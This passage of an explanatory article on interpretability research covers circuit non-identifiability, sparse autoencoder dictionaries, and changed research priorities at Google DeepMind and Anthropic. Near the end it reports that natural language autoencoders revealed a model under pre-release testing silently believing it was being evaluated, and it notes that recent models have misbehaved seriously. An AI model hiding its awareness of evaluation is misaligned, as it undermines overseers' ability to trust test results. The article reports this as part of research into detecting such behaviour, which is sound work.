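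They first looked for subnetworks that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each one, they listed the ways its neurons could be interpreted as logic gates, given the neurons' values. Each subnetwork had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. Under one interpretation, a subnetwork might compute "A or B, but not both", and under another, "A without B, or B without A".

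They also worked in the reverse direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping values, as in causal abstraction. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This suggests that networks with less spare capacity have fewer interpretations, which could matter for language models because they use the same neurons for many tasks.

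These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted every subnetwork that worked, not just the smallest, so some of the 85 may differ only by neurons that aren't needed. Tiny networks trained on logic gates are also very different from language models. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They conclude that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

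In these experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. Such tests could exclude many of the circuits found in the experiments, but would not by themselves distinguish the multiplying pair from the rotated pair, because both account for the entire activation.

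### Useful hypotheses or a minimum requirement

Many researchers who use dictionaries no longer claim to have found a network's true features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". In the discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. Clusters can reveal a pattern worth investigating even if another algorithm would group the data differently.

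Smith and colleagues looked for atoms that separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which also improved the test for the linear probes. The atom was useful whether or not the network has a "question mark" feature, because they could check the pattern in the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such accidental patterns.

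Marks instead sees the main value in controlling a concept for which nobody has labeled data. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that relied on gender when it should have used only information about people's professions. They read the labels of the atoms the classifier used and removed the gender-related atoms, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later proved a good alternative on this task, so Marks is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones, but still considers the argument for it sound.

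This use doesn't require a unique dictionary, but the removed atoms together have to cover the concept. If gender is also part of composed atoms with other labels, or of the reconstruction error, the classifier can still use it.

Nelson and colleagues set a higher standard, calling identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement because researchers use SAEs for steering, interpretation and oversight, often with high stakes. They also mention scientific uses, such as analyzing data about cells or proteins. The findings can change from run to run if the atoms do.

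This requirement seems too strict as a general rule. A hypothesis drawn from an unstable atom can still pass an independent test, and a probe can be reliable without any dictionary. But the requirement is reasonable when the dictionary itself is the evidence, as when someone claims that a concept is absent, counts a network's features or names the parts of a circuit.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that several explanations are acceptable, as in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics make the same predictions. The comparison fits the saddle example, since one can translate the multiplying pair into the rotated pair and back without losing anything. It is less apt for trained dictionaries, which usually have no exact translation between them because they leave different parts of the activation unexplained.

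### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

After the probing experiment, the Google DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stress that the experiment was only one reason. Other groups had reported disappointing results on steering and removing knowledge from models, and most successes came from rather artificial tasks. The team argues that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find problems where SAEs beat simple methods. They still recommend SAEs for investigating puzzling behavior.

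In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes much of the team's SAE work in 2024 as a tactical mistake, because it measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how useful a given reduction in reconstruction error was. The team now judges methods by their results on concrete tasks and tries the simplest ones first. It still calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

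Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers learn less from reading their output. Another is that recent models have misbehaved in serious ways, and investigators need to find out why.

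Neither company has abandoned dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool and presented a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. But Anthropic also uses methods that have no dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one of these, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods.

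A description can express a combination such as "coffee, as part of a brand name" without a separate atom for it. But the identifiability problem remains, because two different descriptions could allow equally good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model computes.
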